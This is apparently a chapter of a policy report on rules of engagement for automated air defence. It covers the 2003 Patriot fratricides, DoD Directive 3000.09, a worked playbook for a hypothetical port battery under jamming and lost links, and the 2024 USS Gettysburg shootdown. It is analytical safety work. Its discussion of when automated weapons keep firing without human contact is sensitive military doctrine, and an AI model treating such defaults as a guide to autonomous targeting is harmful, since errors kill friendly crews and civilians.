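He also describes two crews that did better, although he relies on unnamed sources. About 100 miles to the south, a battery's display relabelled the other F/A-18 in White's pair as a ballistic missile. The crew had an order to launch, but they had more time, and the officers held fire while they examined the flight data. The next day, the crew that had shot down White saw fifteen missile symbols at once and lost contact with the command centre. They had the authority to fire but held back because the officers no longer trusted the display. If these accounts are right, human approval can prevent a wrongful shot when people have time and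 a reason to doubt the machine.

The defence of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado applies only partly to the F/A-18 case. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, although the published summary gave no details. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considered that unfair hindsight, and Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

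### Why the crews trusted the display

The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war and said this was no surprise, since many training exercises had shown the same thing. The Board was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper repair. According to Government Executive's account of the Army's lessons-learned briefing, too many queries had overloaded aircraft transponders in earlier tests and exercises. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, says in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* that the problem was not properly fixed because IFF did not get the attention that expensive, highly visible weapons programmes did.

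The Board also found that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Navy ships shared far less information than people assumed. A battery could be "very much alone", and sometimes even its link to battalion headquarters was weak. The battery that shot down the Tornado was an extreme case of this general problem.

The Board's criticism most relevant to rules of engagement concerns how the Army used Patriot. The system operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged, even a very low error rate could produce a wrongful shot, as in the port example on a quiet day.

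US Patriot units made 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Board counted eight of the missile engagements as successes and one as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties. The Army Research Laboratory reports that 18% of engagements, or two of the 11, were fratricides, meaning attacks on the force's own side. This figure excludes the F-16 because the Patriot never fired at it.

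The 18% is the share of Patriot launches that were mistakes. It does not measure the risk of flying, which was about one loss per 20,000 sorties. Eleven engagements are also too few to establish a general rate. If they were a random sample, the true share of mistaken launches could plausibly range from about 2% to 52%.

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the laboratory in 2004 how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that they mostly cannot, and that when something unusual happens, they are slow to notice it and even slower to take over.

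In his 2007 report, Hawley explains how training made this worse. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and neither operator training nor battle procedures covered it. Nobody tested the common assumption that operators would make up for the software's mistakes. Crews practised fixed routines, and the Army put inexperienced people in key positions. Some had also lost the habit of following aircraft. According to the lessons-learned briefing, officers who controlled Patriot fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years.

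The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A nearly autonomous response made sense for that task. Patriot operates lower down, in crowded airspace where it is much easier to misidentify a track. Under early guidance, crews were not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which the Army used the mode against Scuds and became very confident in it.

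Hawley has a stake in this explanation, since he had warned against relying on automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, but criticisms by the Army and British boards support it. The Army's board criticised "rote drills" and said the system was too lethal for crews with such limited training. The British board criticised training that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

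Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, describes a widespread belief in the treaty talks on autonomous weapons that human control of the trigger pull is the solution to the weapons' risks. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had that control and still fired on a friendly aircraft.

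### What changed afterwards

The RAF commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check between each aircraft and a control authority after take-off. The ministry said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. These measures would help a crew discover an IFF failure in time to use the emergency procedure, but they would not change the Patriot's criteria.

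After White's death, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically authorised it. This is hard to reconcile with the American principle that unit commanders always keep the right to defend their units. Getting authorisation was also often too slow for ballistic missiles, and in Hawley's view the restriction effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested during the war. Similar limits were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

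The Army rewrote much of the software and tried moving the decision to fire from the two soldiers in the control station to a larger team at battalion level. In the operational test, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley blames the training in part. Managers had to produce a plan for correcting faulty equipment, but faulty training was harder to fix because the test evaluators had no power to demand a plan for it.

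By 2017 the Army accepted that the system could be wrong. Trainees practised handling incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the system's labels. But courses were not much longer, soldiers still moved on before they became proficient, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

### Where careful drafting could have helped

The table matches the main faults to the drafting step that should have caught each one. The wording is illustrative.

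| Fault | Drafting step | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| The missile criteria fitted a descending Tornado | Turning test results into limits | "Use only the anti-radiation missile profiles approved for this theatre." |
| A missing IFF reply seemed to confirm a label that already relied on it | Defining positive identification | "A missing IFF reply does not confirm the system's label." |
| The battery had no direct link to headquarters and no Mode 1 codes | Assigning authority in a degraded state | "Without these, engage an anti-radiation missile track only at the last safe moment." |
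| Planners ignored Patriot positions when they wrote the return procedures | Limiting the area of use | "Keep return routes outside Patriot firing arcs, or set up a protected corridor." |
| A radar locked on while its crew was reportedly under cover | Deciding who activates the system | "No automatic mode, including radar lock, without an operator at the console." |
| An order to get ready caused a launch | Checking orders against the machine's modes | "Leave automatic mode before bringing launchers to ready." |
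| Units did not share reports of false tracks | Revising the rules | "Report false tracks to every battery. Until they are explained, check a track's speed before firing." |

This was harder than it looks in hindsight. The link between "ready" and "fire", for example, came from a safety measure that commanders improvised during the war. But testers already knew about the IFF failures and the misclassified tracks, and a drafter could have learned of them before the invasion by asking for the test reports.

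Some of the rules would also have had drawbacks. Waiting until the last safe moment to fire would probably have saved the Tornado, but against a real missile it could leave no time for a second shot. The speed check also takes time. Riggs reports that the console could show whether a target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the missiles that killed White were leaving the launchers before anyone could look.

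Better-worded rules would not have taught crews when to doubt the display. A directive could have barred any crew that had not practised with false tracks from using automatic mode, but few crews in Kuwait could have met that condition. Raytheon's trainer there told the battalion that he could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks for practice.

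## Writing what happens when inputs are contested

Patriot's battle procedures in 2003 did not cover misclassified tracks, so each crew had seconds to decide whether to keep trusting its display. A drafter can make much of that decision in advance by writing triggers, which are observable events or measured values that require the crew to change the operating mode or the post that holds engagement authority. Triggers deal with contested inputs, meaning sensor, identification or link data that an enemy is jamming or falsifying, or that conflicts with other data.

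A usable rule states what the crew measures, who declares the degraded state, who must hear about it, and what changes immediately. "If identification becomes unreliable, exercise caution" is too vague to serve as a trigger because two officers on the same watch could disagree about whether it applied, and neither would know what to do differently.

### What to measure

The table gives a vague and a usable trigger for five common signs of trouble at the port. The values are invented.

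| Sign | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Missing IFF replies | "Aircraft are not answering" | Two aircraft that the control tower knows to be friendly fail to answer within ten minutes |
| Sensor disagreement | "The sensors conflict" | For five seconds, radar and camera place an object more than 200 metres apart or classify it differently |
| Position jumps | "Satellite signals seem false" | The receiver places the battery more than 20 metres from its surveyed position, or the camera misses the lighthouse by more than half a degree |
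| Link loss | "Headquarters is out of contact" | The automatic signal that headquarters sends every five seconds stops for 30 seconds |
| Rise in hostile calls | "Unusually many hostile tracks" | Three "hostile" labels in an hour that no other source confirms |

The IFF trigger counts missing replies only from aircraft known to be friendly, because a missing reply from an unknown aircraft doesn't show whether the battery's own equipment is working. The battery that shot down the Tornado had not loaded its Mode 1 codes, and a test query to any friendly aircraft using that mode could have revealed the problem. Undeclared IFF faults were also involved in the 2024 shootdown by USS Gettysburg.

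The position check takes almost no effort at a fixed site because the battery does not move, so any movement shown on the satellite receiver is an error. Heading needs a separate check because the receiver can show the right position while the stored boundaries point the wrong way. The link trigger relies on a regular signal because, without one, a cut cable would look the same as a headquarters that is not sending messages.

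Counting hostile calls would catch a sudden flood of them, like the fifteen missile symbols that one Patriot crew saw at once, but could miss a fourfold rise in errors for nearly two days. In ordinary traffic, the port's system makes 3.6 false calls a day, or 0.15 an hour. If they arrive at random, three will fall in the same clock hour about once in 12 weeks, so the trigger would rarely disturb the crew needlessly. But when jamming raises the number to 14.4 a day, three in an hour still happens only about once in 43 hours. A quicker test is to fly the battery's own small drone across the sector at the start of each watch and see how the software labels it.

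Triggers should put the battery into a degraded state quickly and let it out slowly. Otherwise a weak signal will flip the state back and forth, and the crew will lose track of which rules apply. It is reasonable to require ten minutes of clean data before the battery returns to its normal state. An enemy could keep the battery degraded by jamming for a few seconds every nine minutes, so the battery commander should be able to end the state early after a successful test with a known object.

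American policy requires some of the mechanisms for this. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a monitoring regime before fielding, to catch changes in surroundings, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. It also requires every interface to give operators "transparent feedback on system status". The directive leaves others to set the actual values, but it calls for tailored testing of each new operating state, which is a reason to build the playbook's states around modes that the engineers have already tested.

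### Who declares the state, and who must hear

Software can watch most of these values better than a crew can. Products with rule-based alerts are already on the market. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) describes one, Palantir's MetaConstellation, which by the company's account notifies users when conditions they have defined are met. At the port, the software or any member of the crew may declare a stricter state, and only the battery commander may cancel it. If declaring it were one officer's job, that officer might put it off during a raid, since it makes the battery less able to shoot. The drawback is that a nervous operator can slow the whole battery with a false declaration.

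Vestner's list of items for ROE includes reports to a superior, but when the system is degraded the crew has to tell others too. Controllers in the tower need to know that the battery may not recognise friendly aircraft, so that they can keep those aircraft away. Crews of neighbouring batteries need to know because they may be relying on the same faulty data. The harbour master also needs to be told, and may have to hold the ferries.

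A battery that has lost its link can't report the loss over that link, so the rule has to cover headquarters as well as the battery. When headquarters stops receiving the battery's signal, it warns aircraft without waiting for a report.

As soon as anyone declares a degraded state, automatic mode stops unless the playbook allows it in that state, and the identification officer stops counting the suspect source as evidence. Any approval to fire that depended on that source also lapses, and the watch officer has to give it again.

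### When the human sees the same bad data

Ending the list of triggers with "if in doubt, ask the operator" helps only if the operator has information that the system lacks. On the port's busy day with jamming, the system makes 16 correct "hostile" calls and 14.4 false ones, so 53% are right. An officer looking at the same radar tracks has no better basis for telling the correct calls from the false ones.

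Suppose a camera checks the same calls, and confirms 90% of the real drones but also 10% of the harmless objects. What its agreement is worth depends on how often one cause fools both sensors:

| Share of the radar's false calls that also fool the camera for the same reason | Confirmed drones | Confirmed harmless objects | Share of confirmed calls that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 1.4 | 91% |
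| A quarter | 14.4 | 4.7 | 75% |
| All | 14.4 | 14.4 | 50% |

In the last row, waiting for the camera is slightly worse than trusting the radar alone, because the camera misses some real drones and rejects no false detections. The three Patriot crews whose confidence rose together before the F/A-18 shootdown were in a situation roughly like the one in that row.

A drafter can judge whether two sources are independent by tracing both back to see what they share. Two radars may share a power supply or a software version. A camera that points wherever the radar directs it will find nothing if the radar has the wrong bearing. A track reported by a neighbouring unit may be the battery's own track coming back over the data link. The drafter can also ask the engineers to switch one source off, or feed it false data, and see what happens to the other.

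Software that merges many feeds makes the tracing harder. MetaConstellation combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media posts, according to Wood and colleagues. An officer who sees one symbol can't tell how many feeds support it. Under the port's playbook, a merged track counts as a single source unless the display lists its inputs.

The best second source is often an ordinary one. A lookout with binoculars does not depend on the radar, though darkness and fog stop the lookout from seeing and also degrade the camera. A phone call to the control tower can establish that a light aircraft left an airfield ten minutes ago, which no sensor on the quay can measure.

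### Four defaults after a lost link

For the port battery, "the link" can mean the link to headquarters, the cable between the console and the gun, or the radio link to each interceptor drone in flight. Losing the headquarters link cuts off orders and the wider air picture, but the crew can still see and stop its own weapons. If the cable or a drone's radio link fails, there may be nobody who can stop the weapon, so the default has to be stricter.

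| Default | What it protects | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Friendly aircraft and civilians | An enemy can disarm the battery with a jammer |
| Continue against targets a human has selected | The defence against threats already identified | The target or its surroundings may have changed, and nobody can call the weapon off |
| Return | The weapon, and people near the target | The drone needs navigation that may also be jammed, and on its way back it can look like an attacker |
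| Go on selecting targets | The defence against new threats | The software chooses on the worst data, perhaps without supervision |

Returning makes sense only for something that flies. A gun's nearest equivalent is to point at a safe bearing and lock.

A sentence in the 2012 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon would not select and engage targets that nobody had selected beforehand. The 2023 version cancelled the 2012 one and does not repeat that sentence.

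The current rule defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may track and prioritise targets, time its fire and home in on them, as long as the operator chooses the targets. It avoids senior review as a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when the link drops has such a mode, even if an operator controls it nearly all the time.

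Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, reads the new wording the same way in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He considers the new definition of a "specific target group" the most significant clarification in the text. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as such a group, but a type of aircraft does not. At the port, an interceptor may therefore continue towards one of five drones that the watch officer approved by track number. If it loses that drone and looks for another of the same model, it has gone beyond what an operator selected.

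The change may have weakened the rule slightly. The old sentence imposed a design requirement, while the new definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do. Human Rights Watch (2023) found similar softening elsewhere in the directive. For example, a duty to "ensure" robustness became a duty to provide "sufficient confidence" in it. The update the White House ordered in June 2026 could alter these definitions again.

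The directive does not forbid a weapon to keep selecting targets either. It prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, as an article in War on the Rocks points out. It also exempts some of them from senior review, including supervised weapons that defend a staffed installation against sudden or massed attacks by missiles, drones and other objects. If the port battery were American, it could probably use that exemption and stay in automatic mode after losing contact with headquarters.

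The exemption covers only weapons whose operators can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Scharre notes that the 2012 text also required the weapon and its supervisors to be in the same place, where someone could shut it down by hand, and that the 2023 text dropped this requirement. If a gun stands two kilometres from its console, its operators can supervise it only through the cable between them, so the gun should stop firing when the cable fails.

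### Onboard guidance under jamming

Many attack drones now use the second default. The operator marks a target on the video feed, and if jamming breaks the link during the approach, onboard software tracks the marked object and steers the drone into it. Wood and colleagues (February 2026) call this "last mile targeting" and distinguish it from weapons that act autonomously throughout an engagement. The ICRC similarly holds that locking on to a target someone has already defined does not by itself make a weapon autonomous.

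Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 using small drones with onboard software, launched from trucks. Its security service, the SBU, said that when some drones lost their signal, the software flew them along a planned route and they detonated on reaching their assigned targets. This is the attacker's own account, and it does not establish how often the software would have found the right aircraft without help.

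A parked bomber is also an easy case because it doesn't move, has a distinctive shape, and sits on a military airfield. The port's interceptors chase moving objects over a harbour, where a light aircraft can cross an interceptor's view just as the target drone turns away. But the interceptors fly for only 15 seconds, which leaves much less time for things to change after approval than a long approach to an air base does.

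### Holding fire or continuing

The case for letting a battery keep firing when it is jammed is that the enemy will bring a transmitter and could otherwise use it to stop the battery from firing. The War on the Rocks article argues that American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and that people can use their judgement before they deploy the weapon. NDTV reports that revised American targeting doctrine says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told the same reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

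Directive 3000.09 leans towards keeping the weapon in action. It lists jamming, spoofing and lost communications among the causes of failure, but adds that minimising failure "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch responds that never engaging may be right for a weapon that lacks meaningful human control or targets people. The ICRC's proposed treaty limits include supervision and, where necessary, self-destruction or self-neutralisation, so a weapon that has lost contact with its operator would have to stop.

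The port's figures give a sense of what continuing costs. If p is the share of "hostile" labels that are right, firing at every labelled object does more good than harm only when

harm from a drone that gets through ÷ harm from hitting something harmless > (1 − p) ÷ p

On the busy day with jamming, p is 53% and the right-hand side is about 0.9, so the formula favors firing only if letting a drone through is at least nearly as bad as hitting a harmless object. In a raid on fuel tanks, it may well be much worse. On a quiet day with the same jamming, p falls to about 5%, and letting a drone through would have to be about 20 times as bad. One default therefore cannot suit both days. The formula also leaves out the law, which does not let a crew fire at an aircraft that may be civilian just because firing gives better results on average.

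It also shows a weakness in the case for continuing. An enemy who knows that the battery will keep firing through jamming can jam it without sending any drones and let it shoot at the port's own traffic. Either default gives the enemy something to exploit if it applies everywhere. Several conditions can limit when a default applies.

The crew may fire in self-defence at a drone diving at the battery, even if it has lost contact with headquarters. But the crew that shot down the Tornado also believed it was defending itself. Before relying on the right of self-defence, a crew has to establish that it is under attack. At the port, someone must see the drone diving, by eye or on camera, or a source unaffected by the fault must confirm it.

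The harm a mistake can do depends on the type of target. Continuing on poor data may waste little more than ammunition if the object can only be a drone or a gull, but the default should be to hold fire if it could be a crewed aircraft.

Civilians on the ground or the water matter in the same way. Over the city, even a correct shot can kill someone, so poor identification adds to a risk that the crew already has to weigh. The battery can therefore keep firing over the closed seaward sector in conditions that would require it to hold fire on the landward side.

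### The port's one-page playbook

The playbook below combines these rules with the authority table. For its fourth state, sensors in conflict, it uses the table's entries for a jammed radar but forbids automatic mode altogether. All values are illustrative.

| | Normal | Identification degraded | Link lost | Sensors in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | All checks passed at the start of the watch | Two known friends fail to answer IFF in ten minutes; three unconfirmed "hostile" labels in an hour; or a radar jamming warning | No signal from headquarters for 30 seconds | Radar and camera disagree about two or more tracks for five seconds, or a position or lighthouse check fails |
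| Who permits fire | Watch officer for drones; battery commander for crewed aircraft | Watch officer and deputy for drones; battery commander for crewed aircraft | Watch officer for drones; battery commander for crewed aircraft | Watch officer and deputy for drones; battery commander for crewed aircraft |
| Permitted targets | Hostile drones; crewed aircraft that the regional commander has declared hostile | The same, if a source that the fault does not affect confirms them | Drones that the battery's own sensors identify as hostile; crewed aircraft only if they are attacking | Objects that a person sees attacking, or that a third source confirms |
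| Automatic mode | Two listed drone types, closed seaward sector | Off, unless the test annex covers the fault and the battery commander selects it | As normal, if the battery commander selects it and the harbour master confirms the closure by telephone | Off |
| Time limit | 20 minutes per activation | 10 minutes per activation; commander reviews the state every 30 minutes | Orders stay in force; flight plans count as out of date after 30 minutes | Commander withdraws the system if the conflict lasts 30 minutes |
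| Return to normal | — | Ten clean minutes, and two known friends answer IFF | Ten unbroken minutes, and headquarters repeats its current orders | Engineers or crew find the cause, and a test drone appears correctly on both sensors |

These lines apply in every state:

- If two states apply, follow the stricter entry in each row.
- Tell the control tower, the harbour master, headquarters and the neighbouring battery about every change of state.
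- The crew may fire in self-defence at a drone that someone sees diving at the battery.
- A conflict over a single track blocks fire at that track only.
- If headquarters' data stops after an approval, the approval lasts three more minutes. It covers only the numbered tracks, and the camera must confirm each of them again.
- An interceptor that loses its radio link continues only while it holds the drone it was sent after. Otherwise it ditches in the closed sector.

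The time limit for a lost link applies to information but not to orders. Flight plans go out of date on their own, and a crew relying on an hour-old list would mistake late departures for intruders.

### One attack, minute by minute

On a clear evening, headquarters warns of a possible raid. The harbour master has closed the seaward sector and no ferry is moving. The attacking drones fly at 50 metres per second, or three kilometres a minute.

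| Time | What happens | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| 19:00 | All checks are good, so the state is normal | The watch officer selects automatic mode to seaward for 20 minutes |
| 19:01 | A patrol aircraft and a rescue helicopter, both talking to the tower, fail to answer IFF | The software declares identification degraded and switches automatic mode off; the crew informs the tower and the others on the list |
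| 19:02 | A coastal radar outside the jamming reports five tracks 12 km out, through headquarters | The identification officer finds no matching flight plan and declares them hostile; the watch officer and deputy approve all five by number |
| 19:03 | The link to headquarters goes dead with the drones 9 km out | At 19:03:30 the software declares the link lost; the approval now has until 19:06 |
| 19:04 | The drones should be 6 km out, where the battery's radar normally finds them, but jamming has left the screen empty | The crew points the camera along the drones' expected path and readies the interceptors |
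| 19:05 | At 3 km the radar finds six tracks and labels all of them hostile | The camera confirms five drones and shows a light aircraft; the crew blocks fire at the sixth track and launches at the five ten seconds later |
| 19:05:25 | Four interceptors hit, including one that lost its radio link but kept its target; the fifth misses | The watch officer turns to the gun, but the light aircraft is behind the last drone |
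| 19:05:50 | The aircraft clears the line of fire with the drone 500 metres from the quay | The watch officer approves a burst, which destroys the drone; burning wreckage damages a crane |
| 19:20 | The signal from headquarters returns | The crew waits ten minutes, receives current orders and tests IFF against two known friends before returning to normal |

The pilot of the light aircraft had missed the notice closing the sector. A gun that kept selecting targets by the radar's labels would have had six targets, the five drones and the aircraft. A battery that held fire as soon as it lost its link would have spared the aircraft but let all five drones through.

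The timing of the attack favours the playbook, because the coastal radar's report arrived a minute before the link failed. Without that report, the crew would have had 15 seconds to decide on six unknown tracks at 3 km, or 2.5 seconds for each. Under the directive's rule on rushed approvals, that counts as automatic fire, which the playbook forbids in this state unless the test annex covers the jamming. Without that coverage, the crew could have fired only in self-defence, and the port might have lost several cranes. A second line from the coastal radar that bypasses headquarters would reduce that risk, provided it runs in a separate trench from the first.

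## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024 and the Kuwait incidents of 2026

In the port example, software warned the crew within a minute that IFF had become unreliable. The sailors who fired on two American jets over the Red Sea in December 2024 had not been warned that their ship's IFF was malfunctioning.

USS Gettysburg, a cruiser, ran air defence for the strike group of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The group was fighting the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking warships with missiles and drones. Gettysburg launched two SM-2 missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected, and both survived. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

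Navy investigators attribute the decision to fire to the Gettysburg's commanding officer, and press accounts of their findings don't describe the ship's Aegis system firing in an automatic mode. The case still matters for autonomous targeting because an automatic mode would have had to rely on the same identification data.

In December 2025, the Navy released its 152-page investigation, the most heavily redacted of four reports on the carrier's deployment, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. Air Force Times quotes the investigation at length and gives the fullest timeline.

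### When it happened

Air Force Times puts the shots at 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. Zulu (Coordinated Universal Time). Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) gives the same figures as local time. Zulu is almost certainly right, because US Central Command's first statement, quoted in Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*, placed the loss in the "early morning hours of 22 December". Yemen is three hours ahead of Zulu, so 11:25 p.m. Zulu on the 21st was 2:25 a.m. there on the 22nd.

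The table assumes that Air Force Times uses Zulu for the whole evening.

| Zulu, 21 December | Yemen time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 17:00 | 20:00 | The strike group launches its first attack on Houthi targets |
| About 18:00 | 21:00 | The Link 16 data network goes down |
| Just after 21:00 | Just after midnight | Link 16 comes back |
| Exact times not public | | The jets turn for home, Gettysburg's watch changes, and a helicopter lands on the cruiser |
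| 23:25–23:26 | 02:25–02:26 | Gettysburg fires two missiles |
| Until almost 23:30 | Until almost 02:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain gives no order to stop |

### Four identification aids

IFF had failed repeatedly during the deployment. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes sailors' descriptions of the failures from the report. Sometimes the display showed old replies. Sometimes it left out replies in Mode 5, an encrypted military mode, or failed to match replies with tracks from a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. A missing reply makes a friendly aircraft look unknown, while an old reply can show it in the wrong place.

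According to an account of the investigation cited by Defense-Aerospace, the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. Crews soon come to see a fault that common as routine. With equipment this unreliable, it is safer to treat IFF as degraded by default and rely on it only after a recent test against a known friend.

Link 16 lets ships and aircraft share tracks. Each aircraft on the network also reports its own position and identity, which can mark it as friendly even when IFF fails. The three-hour outage cannot explain the shootdown by itself, because the network had been back for more than two hours by then, or more than five if the earlier times were local.

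But the network was still unreliable. Investigators found its performance on Gettysburg "noticeably degraded" in the weeks and hours before the shots, and they listed a problem with the self-reported positions among the ship's deficiencies. When the link is restored, the crew may wrongly assume that it shows every friendly aircraft. A playbook could require someone to compare the friendly tracks on the display with the carrier's list of airborne jets before the crew relies on the link again.

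The cruiser's own radar, the SPY-1, was working, but the crew had reduced its coverage while the helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the shots. The crew may therefore have lost tracking history that would have helped them identify the jets. A crew that has tracked a jet for 20 minutes can see that it is returning, but a jet first detected near the end of its approach appears suddenly, as a low-flying missile would. The published accounts do not establish that the radar detected either jet this late.

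The fourth aid was an E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft flying overhead, and its radar was faulty too.

The four problems seem to have had separate causes, and a drafter wants sources that fail independently. But independence helps much less when every source is often unavailable. Four independent sources that are each unavailable a tenth of the time will all be missing at once in one case out of 10,000, but if each is unavailable half the time, this happens in one case out of 16.

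### How "unknown" became "missile"

Gettysburg took no part in planning that night's strikes. The air wing's air-defence briefing had not received full approval or reached every unit. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the finding that the plan was "not well understood on Gettysburg". In the combat information centre, where the crew runs the ship's air defence, members of the watch team did not know when the jets would leave and return or how the Houthis might respond.

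The Houthis then struck back sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Gettysburg's commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, told investigators that the change surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern.

The watch changed while the jets were on their way back. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the cruiser believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. Two of the jets still in the air were labeled "unknown".

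A crew that believes all friendly aircraft have landed will tend to see an unknown object flying towards the carrier as an enemy. The strike group had spent hours fighting off cruise missiles and drones, and the team mistook the jets for more cruise missiles. Investigators wrote of "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. The crew therefore treated the lack of a friendly label as evidence of a threat, when the label was missing because the equipment was not working properly.

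The mistaken belief that all the aircraft had returned may have done more harm than any single sensor fault, and it was probably the easiest error to check. A carrier's staff know which of its aircraft are aboard. A directive could require crews to treat an unknown track on the return route as a possible friend until the carrier confirms by number that all aircraft have landed. The drawback is that a real missile on that route could get closer before the crew responded. If it flew at 280 metres per second and the radar detected it 28 kilometres away, the crew would have 100 seconds in all, so the call to the carrier would have to be very short.

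The Washington Times also quotes the report's finding that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly, but doesn't list them. Speed may have been one, since a jet slows down to land on a carrier and a cruise missile wouldn't need to.

Press accounts don't reveal what Gettysburg's standing orders required when IFF failed. The Navy may have withheld that passage, or the orders may have left the decision to the watch team. The gap matters because it is unclear whether the crew broke a sound rule or followed a poor one, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had done. An official told reporters that key crew members had failed to follow the proper steps, which suggests that some relevant procedure existed.

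### Almost five minutes without an order

At 11:25 the strike group's military lawyer noticed "blue tracks", meaning friendly ones, where the display had shown an anti-ship missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to the investigation, for almost five minutes the battle watch captain did not order anyone to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire.

The reasons are only partly public. Word spread that this might be friendly fire, but people were confused about what the cruiser was shooting at. Even the crew of the first jet initially thought the missile was chasing a drone. Some calls to cease fire were unheard or ignored. Ubiratã Online, which reposted a Business Insider article on the investigation, says people also seemed unsure whether the Houthi attack had ended. An officer who thought the attack was continuing would have had reason to hesitate, since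 a mistaken order to stop could have exposed the carrier.

Both missiles were launched within about a minute, so most of the five-minute delay made no difference to the two jets. An order within the first half-minute might have prevented the second launch. The later minutes mattered for the third jet and any others still in the air.

In standard American air-defence usage, "cease fire" lets missiles already in flight continue to their targets, while "hold fire" requires the crew to stop them if it can. An officer who orders "cease fire" instead of "hold fire" could leave a missile flying toward a friendly aircraft.

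At the port, any member of the crew may stop fire, but that rule covers one battery. A group of ships needs a rule that works between units, such as "If a friendly aircraft reports on a secure circuit that it is under fire, every unit holds fire for 60 seconds at anything that could be a crewed aircraft." Nobody would have to confirm the report first. The secure circuit is meant to keep the enemy from sending false reports, and the time limit keeps a mistaken report from disarming the group for long. Holding fire for 60 seconds is still a serious risk against a missile that arrives in 100 seconds, so units would need permission to resume as soon as someone had accounted for the friendly aircraft.

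### Training or equipment

The Navy's public explanation focuses on people. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing factors: too few chances for the cruiser and the strike group to train together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means sailors speak up, and keep speaking up, when they see something wrong.

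There is good evidence for the first. Gettysburg operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Earlier, a shortage of tankers to refuel the ships had cut a planned group exercise from ten days to two. One strike group official told investigators that they had never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

Officials told reporters that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis. One said the fault in how IFF worked with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". The Navy also began 15 training initiatives.

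The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article lists the IFF and radar malfunctions. Perhaps it means that no malfunction launched a missile by itself. The Navy's summary can mislead in a similar way because it doesn't mention equipment.

The two explanations are compatible, since faulty equipment removed the usual evidence that the jets were friendly, and a crew that had trained more with the carrier might have noticed what was missing. Breaking Defense reports that investigators also faulted people for relying too much on the ship's technology. That criticism is fair to anyone who knew about the faults, but less fair to operators who had just come on watch and hadn't been told. A required handover, in which the outgoing watch reads out the state of each identification aid and the incoming watch repeats it, would have taken about a minute.

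Investigators held the captain responsible and called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, and that his team could not help him regain a clear picture of the situation. He left command in January 2025, at the end of what The Washington Times describes as a standard two-year tour. The Navy has not published any disciplinary results.

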